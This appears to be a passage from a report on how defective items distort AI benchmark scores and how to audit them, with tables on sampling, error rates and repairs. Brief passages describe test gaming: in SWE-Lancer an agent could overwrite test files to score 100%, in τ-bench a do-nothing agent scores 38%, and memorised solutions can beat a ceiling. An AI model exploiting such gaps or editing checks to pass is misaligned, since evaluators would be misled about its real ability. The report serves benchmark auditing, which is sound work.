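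Abu-Daoud and colleagues had four models apply the same criterion to the whole test set. Gemini 2.0 Flash rated 28% of the questions inaccurate and GPT-5 rated 47%, a difference of 19 points due only to the choice of judge. Across all these checks, the estimates run from under 1% to 47%. QIMMA's 0.67% is the least credible, because both the clinicians and much stronger models found many faults that its judges missed. Abu-Daoud and colleagues still describe their data as high quality, which on its own would lead a reader to expect a far lower error rate.

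The way MedAraBench was built helps explain its high error rate. Professional typists copied the questions from scanned exam papers that medical students had posted online. Five language-processing researchers then reviewed the 34,333 questions by hand and removed more than a quarter for missing answers, duplicated options and similar faults. They could spot a missing answer but could not judge whether the medicine was right. The Jais judges placed 52% of the faults in the answer keys. GAT's makers also used typists, but had specialists check the results against the originals, and its mathematics part lost only 2.8% of its questions. Mathematics is also easier to check than medicine, which may account for some of the difference.

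### Size in the second audit

QIMMA's audit discarded ArabicMMLU questions at about 430 times the rate of GAT questions, although the two benchmarks are nearly the same size. In the Jais audit, the rate for ArabicMMLU was less than twice the rate for GAT's mathematics part. The Jais team removed 199 of those mathematics questions, while QIMMA's audit discarded at most one. The Jais judges attributed almost half of the faults to the answer keys, where QIMMA's weaker judges were likely to miss them. ArabicMMLU still has the higher rate, by more than chance could explain, but GAT has many more faulty questions than QIMMA's audit found.

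The weaker contrast doesn't make size a better explanation. *Jais 3* lists sizes before and after the audit for the nine benchmarks that lost at least 20 items, and the rank correlation between original size and removal rate is −0.02. However, the 20-item cutoff biases this sample because it excludes small benchmarks with low removal rates. Losing 20 items means a removal rate of 2% for a benchmark of 1,000 items, but only 0.2% for one of 10,000.

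| Benchmarks included | Number | Rank correlation of size with removal rate |
|---|---|---|
| At least 20 items removed | 9 | −0.02 |
| All | 15 | 0.18 |
| All, counting each dialect question once | 15 | 0.10 |
| All except AraDiCE-Culture | 14 | −0.01 |

Across all fifteen sets the correlation is 0.18, and random shuffling would produce one at least that high about one time in four. The third row deals with Dialectal-Arabic-MMLU, whose 15,675 items are 3,135 questions in five dialects. The correlation disappears in the last row, which leaves out AraDiCE-Culture, the smallest set and the one with the lowest rate, based on a single removed item. With so few benchmarks, a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.6 would fit the data, so the 0.60 found in QIMMA's table can't be ruled out. The result is consistent with the much larger comparison of 167 benchmarks, where the correlation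 was 0.07.

The audit also covers QIAS 2025, a test of Islamic knowledge with 1,000 questions on inheritance and 700 on general topics. The inheritance set lost 10.2% of its questions and the general set lost 1.6%. Almost all the faults in the inheritance questions were in the answer options, which often overlapped or included more than one correct answer. The way the makers wrote these options can explain the sixfold difference in losses, since the two sets are too similar in size for size to account for it.

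### Scores rise but rankings hold

After the audit, models' scores rose by an average of 9.3 points on MedAraBench and by 1 to just over 3 points on the other benchmarks that lost at least 20 items. The Jais team reports that the order of the models is "essentially unchanged". On ArabicMMLU, the eight models in the largest and closed-source groups each gained between 4.00 and 4.25 points. Faulty items had lowered all eight scores by about the same amount, so removing them barely changed the gaps between the models.

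Older and weaker models gained less. On MedAraBench, Gemini 3.8 Flash gained 14.3 points and Jais-2-70B-Chat only 5.7, so the gap between them grew by almost 9 points. Dividing each gain by the share of items removed gives the difference between a model's accuracy on the kept items and on the removed ones. For Gemini 3.8 Flash the difference is 78 points, so it matched the key on at most 22% of the removed items, slightly below the 24% expected from guessing. A strong model scores that low when it consistently picks a different answer, as it would if the keys were wrong.

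The selection method accounts for some of the gain. The team reviewed only items that a strong model had missed, so removing items would raise strong models' scores even if the judges were mistaken. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol were also scored on items they had judged. Judging probably gave them little advantage over the other strong models, because Nemotron 3 Ultra, which was not a judge, gained 13.9 points on MedAraBench.

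### Why audits of the same questions disagree

GSM8K has had even more auditors than MedAraBench, and their results differ just as widely.

| Audit | Questions and method | Defective |
|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues | First 100 questions, including faults in HELM's grader | About 30% |
| Vendrow and colleagues | 300 questions, with a manual check of those that any model missed | 9% |
| Jais team | 1,319 questions in Arabic, with three judges in agreement | 1.0% |
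| Land and Bikel | 1,317 multiple-choice versions, looking for keys that strong models contradict | Under 1% |

Most of this spread comes from what each team counted as an error. Without the grading failures, Truong and colleagues' figure falls to about 2%. Vendrow and colleagues removed questions for ambiguous wording, while the Jais judges accepted a question if a clearly correct answer matched its key. The models used to select questions also matter, because both teams reviewed only questions that at least one model missed, and stronger models miss fewer.

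The rule for combining judges can change a rate just as much. Suppose that 5% of a benchmark's items are defective, and that each of three judges independently flags 80% of the defective items and 5% of the sound ones. Removing only the items that all three judges flag would remove 2.6% of the benchmark. A majority vote would remove 5.2%, and removing every item that any judge flags would remove 18.5%, most of them sound. Real judges share some of their mistakes, so the differences would be smaller, but the Jais team's removal rate is still conservative because it required all judges to agree.

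Auditors also differ in how they choose which items to examine. Truong and colleagues start with the results of 40 to 91 models on each benchmark and assume that a model's average score adequately summarizes its ability. This implies a simpler form of Land and Bikel's formula, in which the floor is 0, the ceiling is 1 and every item separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. On every item, the chance of success then rises with ability, so results on any two items should be positively correlated, as should the result on each item and the total score. A wrong answer key breaks this pattern because stronger models match it less often. Truong and colleagues flag items whose correlations are unusually low or negative.

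Experts reviewed the 50 items that the method ranked most suspicious in each of nine benchmarks. On the benchmark where the method did best, they confirmed that 42 of the 50 (84%) were faulty. This is not the benchmark's error rate, because the experts looked only at the items most likely to be faulty. On GSM8K, Vendrow and colleagues' revision had marked 88 of 997 questions as faulty, and the reviewer found 16 more that it had missed. Some of the 16 may be grading faults, which the earlier revision didn't cover.

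The method misses some defects and flags some sound items. Like the Jais audit, it cannot detect a fault in an item that every model gets right, because the scores on that item don't vary and so cannot correlate with anything. It can also flag a sound question that tests a different skill from the rest of the benchmark. Truong and colleagues tried three related statistics and found that each flagged different items and none caught all the known faults. Using more models from more developers made the flags more accurate, and they recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

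Auditing an agent benchmark requires comparing several files. Tu and colleagues built BenchGuard, which gives a model all of a task's files in a single prompt and asks it to find contradictions between them. They tested it on 50 bioinformatics tasks from BIXBench that experts had already rechecked. The experts had revised 17 of the tasks, in which Tu and colleagues counted 24 separate faults. Five models together identified 20 of the 24, for less than $15.

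BenchGuard also reported problems that were not on the experts' list. Tu and colleagues don't count these as false alarms, because the experts may have overlooked them. In ScienceAgentBench, BenchGuard found 12 defects that the benchmark's makers then confirmed, even though annotators and nine subject specialists had already reviewed the tasks over several rounds. Human review therefore doesn't produce a complete list of defects against which to grade a machine, and the 12 confirmed defects aren't complete either.

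An audit can find more defects when it includes agents' attempts at the tasks. When Tu and colleagues added an agent's program and its grading log to the prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 11 of the 12 confirmed defects instead of 10, though on BIXBench the effect varied between models. The difference was much larger on SWE-bench Verified between OpenAI's engineers, who had many failed solutions to study, and the Auto Benchmark Audit, which had only the task files.

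### When the audit has bugs

An audit is software, and its errors may not show in the percentage it produces. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, recorded the faults they ran into while auditing five safety benchmarks with two models. Their audit edited each item and measured whether scores changed when the meaning changed and stayed the same when only the wording or format did.

They describe five failures:

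- **Edits that never arrive.** One set of format changes went into a field that the new scoring program didn't read. On two benchmarks, every supposedly edited prompt was identical to the original, so the models looked perfectly stable.
- **Unreadable answers.** A program that searched models' replies for an answer could interpret only 44% of one model's replies on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. It counted the other 56% as wrong.
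- **Unfaithful scoring.** One program looked only at the model's most probable next words. When the words it needed were not among them, every measured change came out as exactly zero.
- **Broken pairs.** Resampling the original and edited items separately ignores the fact that they come in pairs, which makes the results look less certain than they are.
- **A measure that doesn't fit the benchmark.** On BBQ, a test of social bias, a fair model should not change its answer when the group in the question changes. A measure that rewards change gives that model a low mark.

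Li and colleagues introduced the zero-change fault while repairing the first failure, and noticed it only because they inspected the underlying probabilities. They set six conditions for treating a result as confirmed, and none of their ten combinations of model and benchmark met them all. No result could have done so, because two of the conditions were still only proposals, so this outcome is not evidence about the benchmarks. The study is small, and Li and colleagues don't claim that their findings apply to other kinds of audit. But similar faults could occur in a search for defective items. If a program failed to pass a reading passage to the judges, they would reject every question about it, and the discard rate would look like evidence of a bad benchmark.

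### Comparing one rate with another

Error rates from the same audit are usually comparable, because the audit applies the same judges and threshold to every benchmark. A strict threshold lowers all the rates but tends to preserve their order. The comparison fails when a weakness in the audit affects one benchmark more than another. QIMMA's judges were poor at the mathematics in GAT, which made GAT look cleaner than it was. The Jais audit is weaker on easy benchmarks, where models miss few items and the judges therefore see few candidates.

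Comparing error rates from different audits requires much more care. No single factor converts QIMMA's rates into the Jais team's, since the ratio between them ranges from 1.7 for ArabicMMLU to about 400 for GAT. The ranking of the benchmarks is more consistent across audits than the rates are, provided that both audits used the same versions.

Comparing error rates from different audits can easily mislead. Gema and colleagues estimated an error rate of 6.5% for MMLU, and QIMMA's audit discarded 3.1% of ArabicMMLU, so ArabicMMLU appears to have about half the error rate. But the Jais team found a rate of 5.3% for ArabicMMLU, which would make the two benchmarks look almost equally good. One team would have to audit both with the same judges and rules to find out which has the lower error rate.

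## How to judge a benchmark before relying on it

Published error rates depend heavily on the auditor, so anyone relying on a benchmark score should check some of the items first. This takes less work than it might seem, because the number of items to check hardly depends on the benchmark's size. It depends much more on the decision being made, since far more defects are acceptable for some decisions than for others.

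### Start with the decision

A benchmark can usually have more defective items when it is used to pick the better of two models than when it is used to claim that a model has reached a certain level. Defects can change which model ranks higher only if one model is marked correct on more of the defective items than the other, and even then they can't create a lead larger than the share of items that are defective.

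A claim about one model's level has no such protection. The table applies the observed-score formula to a model that scores 90%.

| Error rate | Possible accuracy on valid items | Lead over another model that defects alone can't produce |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89.9–90.9% | Over 1 point |
| 5% | 89.5–94.7% | Over 5 points |
| 10% | 88.9–100% | Over 10 points |

If 10% of a benchmark's items are invalid, a model that scores 90% may have answered every valid item correctly or gotten as many as a ninth of them wrong. A hospital that requires 95% accuracy can't tell from this score whether the model qualifies, but a buyer can tell that it beats a rival that scored 70%. On a small benchmark, sampling error adds to the uncertainty in both cases.

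### What the documentation can tell

A benchmark's paper, website and code should explain where the items came from and how the makers processed them. These sources should also explain who wrote the answers, whether the checkers worked out their own answers, what happened when checkers disagreed, and what the makers have corrected since release. Three groups of researchers have made checklists of questions like these.

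In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria covering design, code, documentation and maintenance. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and made eight recommendations, mostly about construct validity, each with a short checklist. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for tests of agents, which has 43 checks according to co-author ddkang's summary, *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*.

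| | Reuel and colleagues | Bean and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks assessed | 24 | 445 | 10 |
| Evidence used | Papers, websites and code | Papers | Tasks, graders and experiments |
| Checks on item validity | Mostly indirect, such as whether subject experts took part | One line on verifying all items | 30 of the 43 checks |
| Main findings | 14 gave no measure of uncertainty; 17 had no easy script for reproducing their results | 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 7 had flawed tasks; 7 had flawed grading |

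The agent checklist comes closest to measuring defects, because Zhu and colleagues ran experiments to confirm the faults they suspected. In τ-bench, which tests agents on jobs such as changing airline bookings, 38% of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible, and an agent passes them by changing nothing. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38%, more than one built on GPT-4o. In SWE-Lancer, a coding benchmark, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without solving any tasks. A user who read only the papers would probably have missed both faults.

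A high checklist score is harder to interpret. Reuel and colleagues give each criterion up to 15 points and equal weight, so listing a contact person earns as much as involving subject experts. They describe their checklist as a guide to "minimum quality assurances". Bean and colleagues applied their own recommendations to GSM8K and judged it "a generally valid benchmark", but Vendrow and colleagues found that 9% of the questions they sampled were defective. These findings are compatible because the first mainly concerns construct validity and the second item validity, but a user who used only the checklist would not learn about the defects.

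The documentation may also leave out facts a user needs. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues reviewed about 110 studies for the European Commission's research centre in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* and reported that it is often hard to trace who made a benchmark's data, when and how. Reusing data makes its origin harder to trace, and Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of benchmarks took data from earlier ones.

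Even good documentation can't show that a benchmark's answers are right. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) warn against treating reported annotator agreement as evidence that labels are valid.

Nobody appears to have tested whether benchmarks with higher checklist scores have lower error rates. MMLU had the lowest overall score in Reuel and colleagues' assessment, at 5.5 out of 15, while GPQA had 11.0. Auditors have found a higher error rate in MMLU than in GPQA Diamond, but a comparison of only two benchmarks would give this result half the time by chance.

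*BenchBench* (2026), a study of benchmarks written by six language models, comes closest to testing whether documentation predicts flawed items, but it used automatic checks of the items rather than documentation scores. Two people reviewed a sample of 146 items, and at least one of them found a fatal flaw in 5. Models whose items had more fatal flaws also tended to have more items that the automatic checks marked as broken, with a correlation of 0.46. With only six models, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.57 to 1.00, so the true relation could be strong, absent or reversed. For now, documentation is most useful for deciding which parts of a benchmark to sample.

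### Auditing a random sample

If reviewers check 100 randomly chosen items and find three defective, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%, whether the benchmark has 3,000 items or 30,000. Benchmark size affects the interval only through a correction for the share of items checked, which multiplies the standard error by √((N − n)/(N − 1)) for a sample of n items out of N. This factor is 0.98 for 3,000 items and 0.998 for 30,000.

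The correction is useful when the sample is a large part of the benchmark. *Benchmarks as Software* describes an audit of 34 random tasks from an 80-task draft of Harbor-Index, which was drawn from 29 other benchmarks. Reviewers confirmed defects in at least 12 of the 34, or 35%. The margin of error would normally be about 16 points, but the correction reduces it to 12.

For a large benchmark, only a larger sample narrows the interval.

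| Items checked | Defective | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 0.6–8.5% |
| 300 | 9 | 1.4–5.6% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 2.0–4.3% |

A user who only needs to rule out an error rate above 10% can stop after checking the first hundred items. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take several hundred more. If the first hundred contain no defects, the rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of three.

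Defects tend to cluster in particular sources or subjects, and a simple random sample can miss a small cluster. The remedy is to draw a separate sample from each source or subject and weight the results by its share of the benchmark. If source i supplies a share wᵢ of the items and reviewers find a defect rate of rᵢ among the nᵢ items they check, the estimate is the weighted sum Σ wᵢrᵢ, and its standard error is:

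SE = √(Σ wᵢ²rᵢ(1 − rᵢ)/nᵢ)

Reviewers should answer each item before they see the key, because a plausible wrong answer is easy to accept. They also need to see how the grader treats real responses, since 28 of the 30 faults in the GSM8K sample on HELM were in the grading. It also helps to record the cause of each problem, which Harvey and colleagues classify as plain error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity or differences between annotators' backgrounds. A plain error may need only a new answer key, while an ambiguous question needs new wording.

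Two automatic tests can cover every task in an agent benchmark. The reference solution should pass every task, and an agent that does nothing should fail every task. Zhu and colleagues recommend the first test, and the second would have exposed the fault in τ-bench.

### Checking the items that strong models fail

Reviewers can find defects faster by starting with the items that strong models get wrong. OpenAI did this with SWE-bench Verified and later ran a similar audit on SWE-Bench Pro, which it had recommended as a replacement. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*, the best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

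This method becomes more efficient as models improve, because defective tasks make up a larger share of the failures. Wang and colleagues' automated auditor found major defects in 11.6% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks. If models fail all of those tasks, they account for about 15% of failures when the pass rate is 23.3% and almost 60% when it is 80.3%.

A benchmark's error rate is the share of defective items among all its items, not just among those that models fail. Suppose strong models fail 10% of the items and reviewers find half of those defective. The error rate is then at least 5%, since the items that models pass may also contain defects. If the reviewers also check a random sample of the passed items and find 1% defective, the estimate becomes 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 1% = 5.9%.

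Reviewing only the items that an automated check flags can miss most of the defects. Moore and Diana (2026), in *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items*, describe a study of 87 clinical pharmacology questions in which a question was flagged when two models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. The rates they report correspond to catching 6 of 17 faulty questions and wrongly flagging 5 sound ones. In the Harbor-Index audit, people reviewed both the tasks that the automated auditor had flagged and those it had passed. They found several faults it had missed, including a wrong reference answer and a grader that gave inconsistent results.

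### Dropping, repairing or reporting a ceiling

Dropping defective items is the quickest fix, and it noticeably raised scores in Wang and colleagues' audit. But the remaining items may be easier or cover different topics, so the shorter benchmark may not measure quite the same thing.

Dropping items also makes scores hard to compare when testers drop different ones. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports results on 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 don't run reliably on its computers. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and all 500 for later models. A model that scores 75% on 477 tasks would score 71.6% on the full 500 if it failed the other 23. That 3.4-point difference is nearly as large as the range of scores among the top 15 agents on the leaderboard that Wang and colleagues used.

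Repairing items preserves the benchmark's coverage but can introduce new faults. Balepur and colleagues asked three language models to correct questions from TruthfulQA, giving them a list of each question's writing flaws. The share of questions with at least two flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, depending on the model. However, 56% to 68% of the rewritten questions had a flaw that the original did not. Language models also detected the flaws, so some of the new ones may be false alarms. Many writing flaws also don't make a question invalid.

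Some faults introduced by repairs are easier to confirm. One MMLU-Pro question is about how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles, and the keyed answer is "zero". A language model added the option "does not change", which means the same thing. Filtering can also reduce one fault while making another more common. In GoldenSwag, a filtered version of HellaSwag, 4% of questions have several correct answers, down from 18%, but 79% have options that don't fit the question grammatically, up from 68%.

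A rewritten question can also read well but test different content from the original. Moore and Diana cite a trial in which software revised 20 economics questions. Experts judged 17 of the revised questions free of writing flaws, but only 14 still tested the intended content. Someone other than the person or model that revised a question should therefore compare the new version with the old one.

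Reviewers can also set aside items they can't settle, as *HLE-Verified* did with 689 questions. After repairs, models' accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points on the questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. This shows how much repairs can affect a score, but it doesn't prove that the new answers are right, because adopting the models' answers would have the same effect.

A user who can't change the benchmark can report a ceiling of 1 − e beside the score, where e is the share of defective items. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's audit puts the ceiling at about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so a reader who knew the ceiling would expect little further progress. However, a model that has memorised the expected solutions can exceed the ceiling, and the ceiling doesn't show which models the defects favour.

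### Versions and maintenance

A benchmark's error rate can change after release. Terminal-Bench launched in May 2025, and its team replaced version 1.0 that November because users had found problems with tasks and the team was dissatisfied with how it had checked them (Terminal-Bench, 2025). Version 2.0 went through human review, audits with language models and deliberate attempts to cheat its tests, but within months users had more than 50 open reports of defects. Version 2.1, released in May 2026, fixed 28 of the 89 tasks (Terminal-Bench, 2026).

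*Benchmarks as Software* sorts the problems in those 28 tasks into three overlapping groups. In 57% of the tasks, the instruction didn't match the tests. For example, one task's tests required the agent to leave a database file unchanged, but the instruction didn't mention this. In 29%, the computer provided too little memory, time or other resources. In 43%, outside software or websites had changed after release and broken the task. Checks before release can't catch such changes, but benchmark makers can guard against them by freezing the versions of outside software or avoiding it. Zhu and colleagues found the same problem in OSWorld, where website changes had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks and lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 points.

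The Terminal-Bench team uses agents to collect evidence, including user reports and past attempts at each task. Other agents propose a diagnosis and a repair, and rerun the reference solution. A maintainer has to approve each repair before the benchmark changes. This approval matters because only 57% of the tasks that the agents flagged were among the 28 that the team eventually repaired. The agents also missed 29% of the repaired tasks.

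The repairs changed scores much more than rankings. Among 19 agents tested on both versions, scores moved by up to 12 points, but no agent moved more than three places and the rank correlation was 0.96. Scores from version 2.0 are therefore still a reasonable guide to those agents' rough order, but not to how many tasks each could do. Five repaired tasks accounted for almost two-thirds of the total change in pass rates, so a few faulty graders can badly distort a benchmark of 89 tasks.

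A benchmark's version also needs to specify its time limits. More than half of the failed attempts on version 2.1 ran out of time. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with one agent program than with another, but most of that gap disappeared when both had much longer to finish.

The Terminal-Bench team now revises the benchmark continuously and uses version numbers to show which scores are comparable. When the first number changes, testers have to rerun their models. Version 4.0 fixed another 19 tasks and removed those that all the latest models solved in five out of five attempts. Removing such tasks can raise the error rate, as with Gupta and colleagues' filter.

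Users of other benchmarks should look for the same three things: a version number beside each score, a dated list of corrections and a way to report faults. If a benchmark lists no corrections, it may have no faults, or its makers may not have checked for them.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an accounting firm wants to use a benchmark of 12,000 questions to choose between two models, X and Y. The documentation lists three sources for the questions, so the firm has reviewers check 100 random questions from each source.

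| Source | Questions | Checked | Defective | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National exams | 6,000 | 100 | 1 | 93% | 87% |
| Textbooks | 3,000 | 100 | 2 | 91% | 85% |
| Quiz websites | 3,000 | 100 | 32 | 62% | 84% |
| All | 12,000 | 300 | 35 | 84.8% | 85.8% |

The estimated error rate is 0.5 × 1% + 0.25 × 2% + 0.25 × 32%, or 9.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6.4% to 11.6%. Dividing the 35 errors by the 300 sampled items would give 11.7%, which is too high because the quiz websites supplied a third of the sample but only a quarter of the benchmark.

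Y leads by one point. With 12,000 questions, that lead is unlikely to be due to chance, but a 9% error rate could easily produce it. Y's score of 84% on the quiz questions is also suspicious. Even if only 23% of them are defective, the low end of the interval for that source, a model that never matched a faulty key could score at most 77%. Y must therefore be matching many of the faulty keys, perhaps because it saw the websites in training.

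The reviewers find that most of the 32 defects are separate mistakes, so no single correction would fix them all. After confirming that the exams and textbooks cover the same topics, the firm drops the quiz questions and records which ones it removed so that others can reproduce the scores. The estimated error rate for the remaining 9,000 questions is 1.3%, with an interval of about 0.2% to 4.1% by a method suited to small counts. X now leads 92.3% to 86.3%. This six-point lead is larger than the highest plausible error rate, so the firm chooses X.

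If two reviewers each spend ten minutes on a question, the audit takes 100 hours. Checking the whole benchmark the same way would take 4,000 hours.

The firm also wants to tell clients that X answers at least 95% of such questions correctly. At an error rate of 4.1%, X's accuracy on valid questions could be between 92.0% and 96.3%, so the audit doesn't support the claim. If the rate is close to the estimate of 1.3%, X's accuracy is at most 93.6% and the claim is false. The firm can use the benchmark to choose X, but it would need a larger audit before telling clients whether X reaches 95%.
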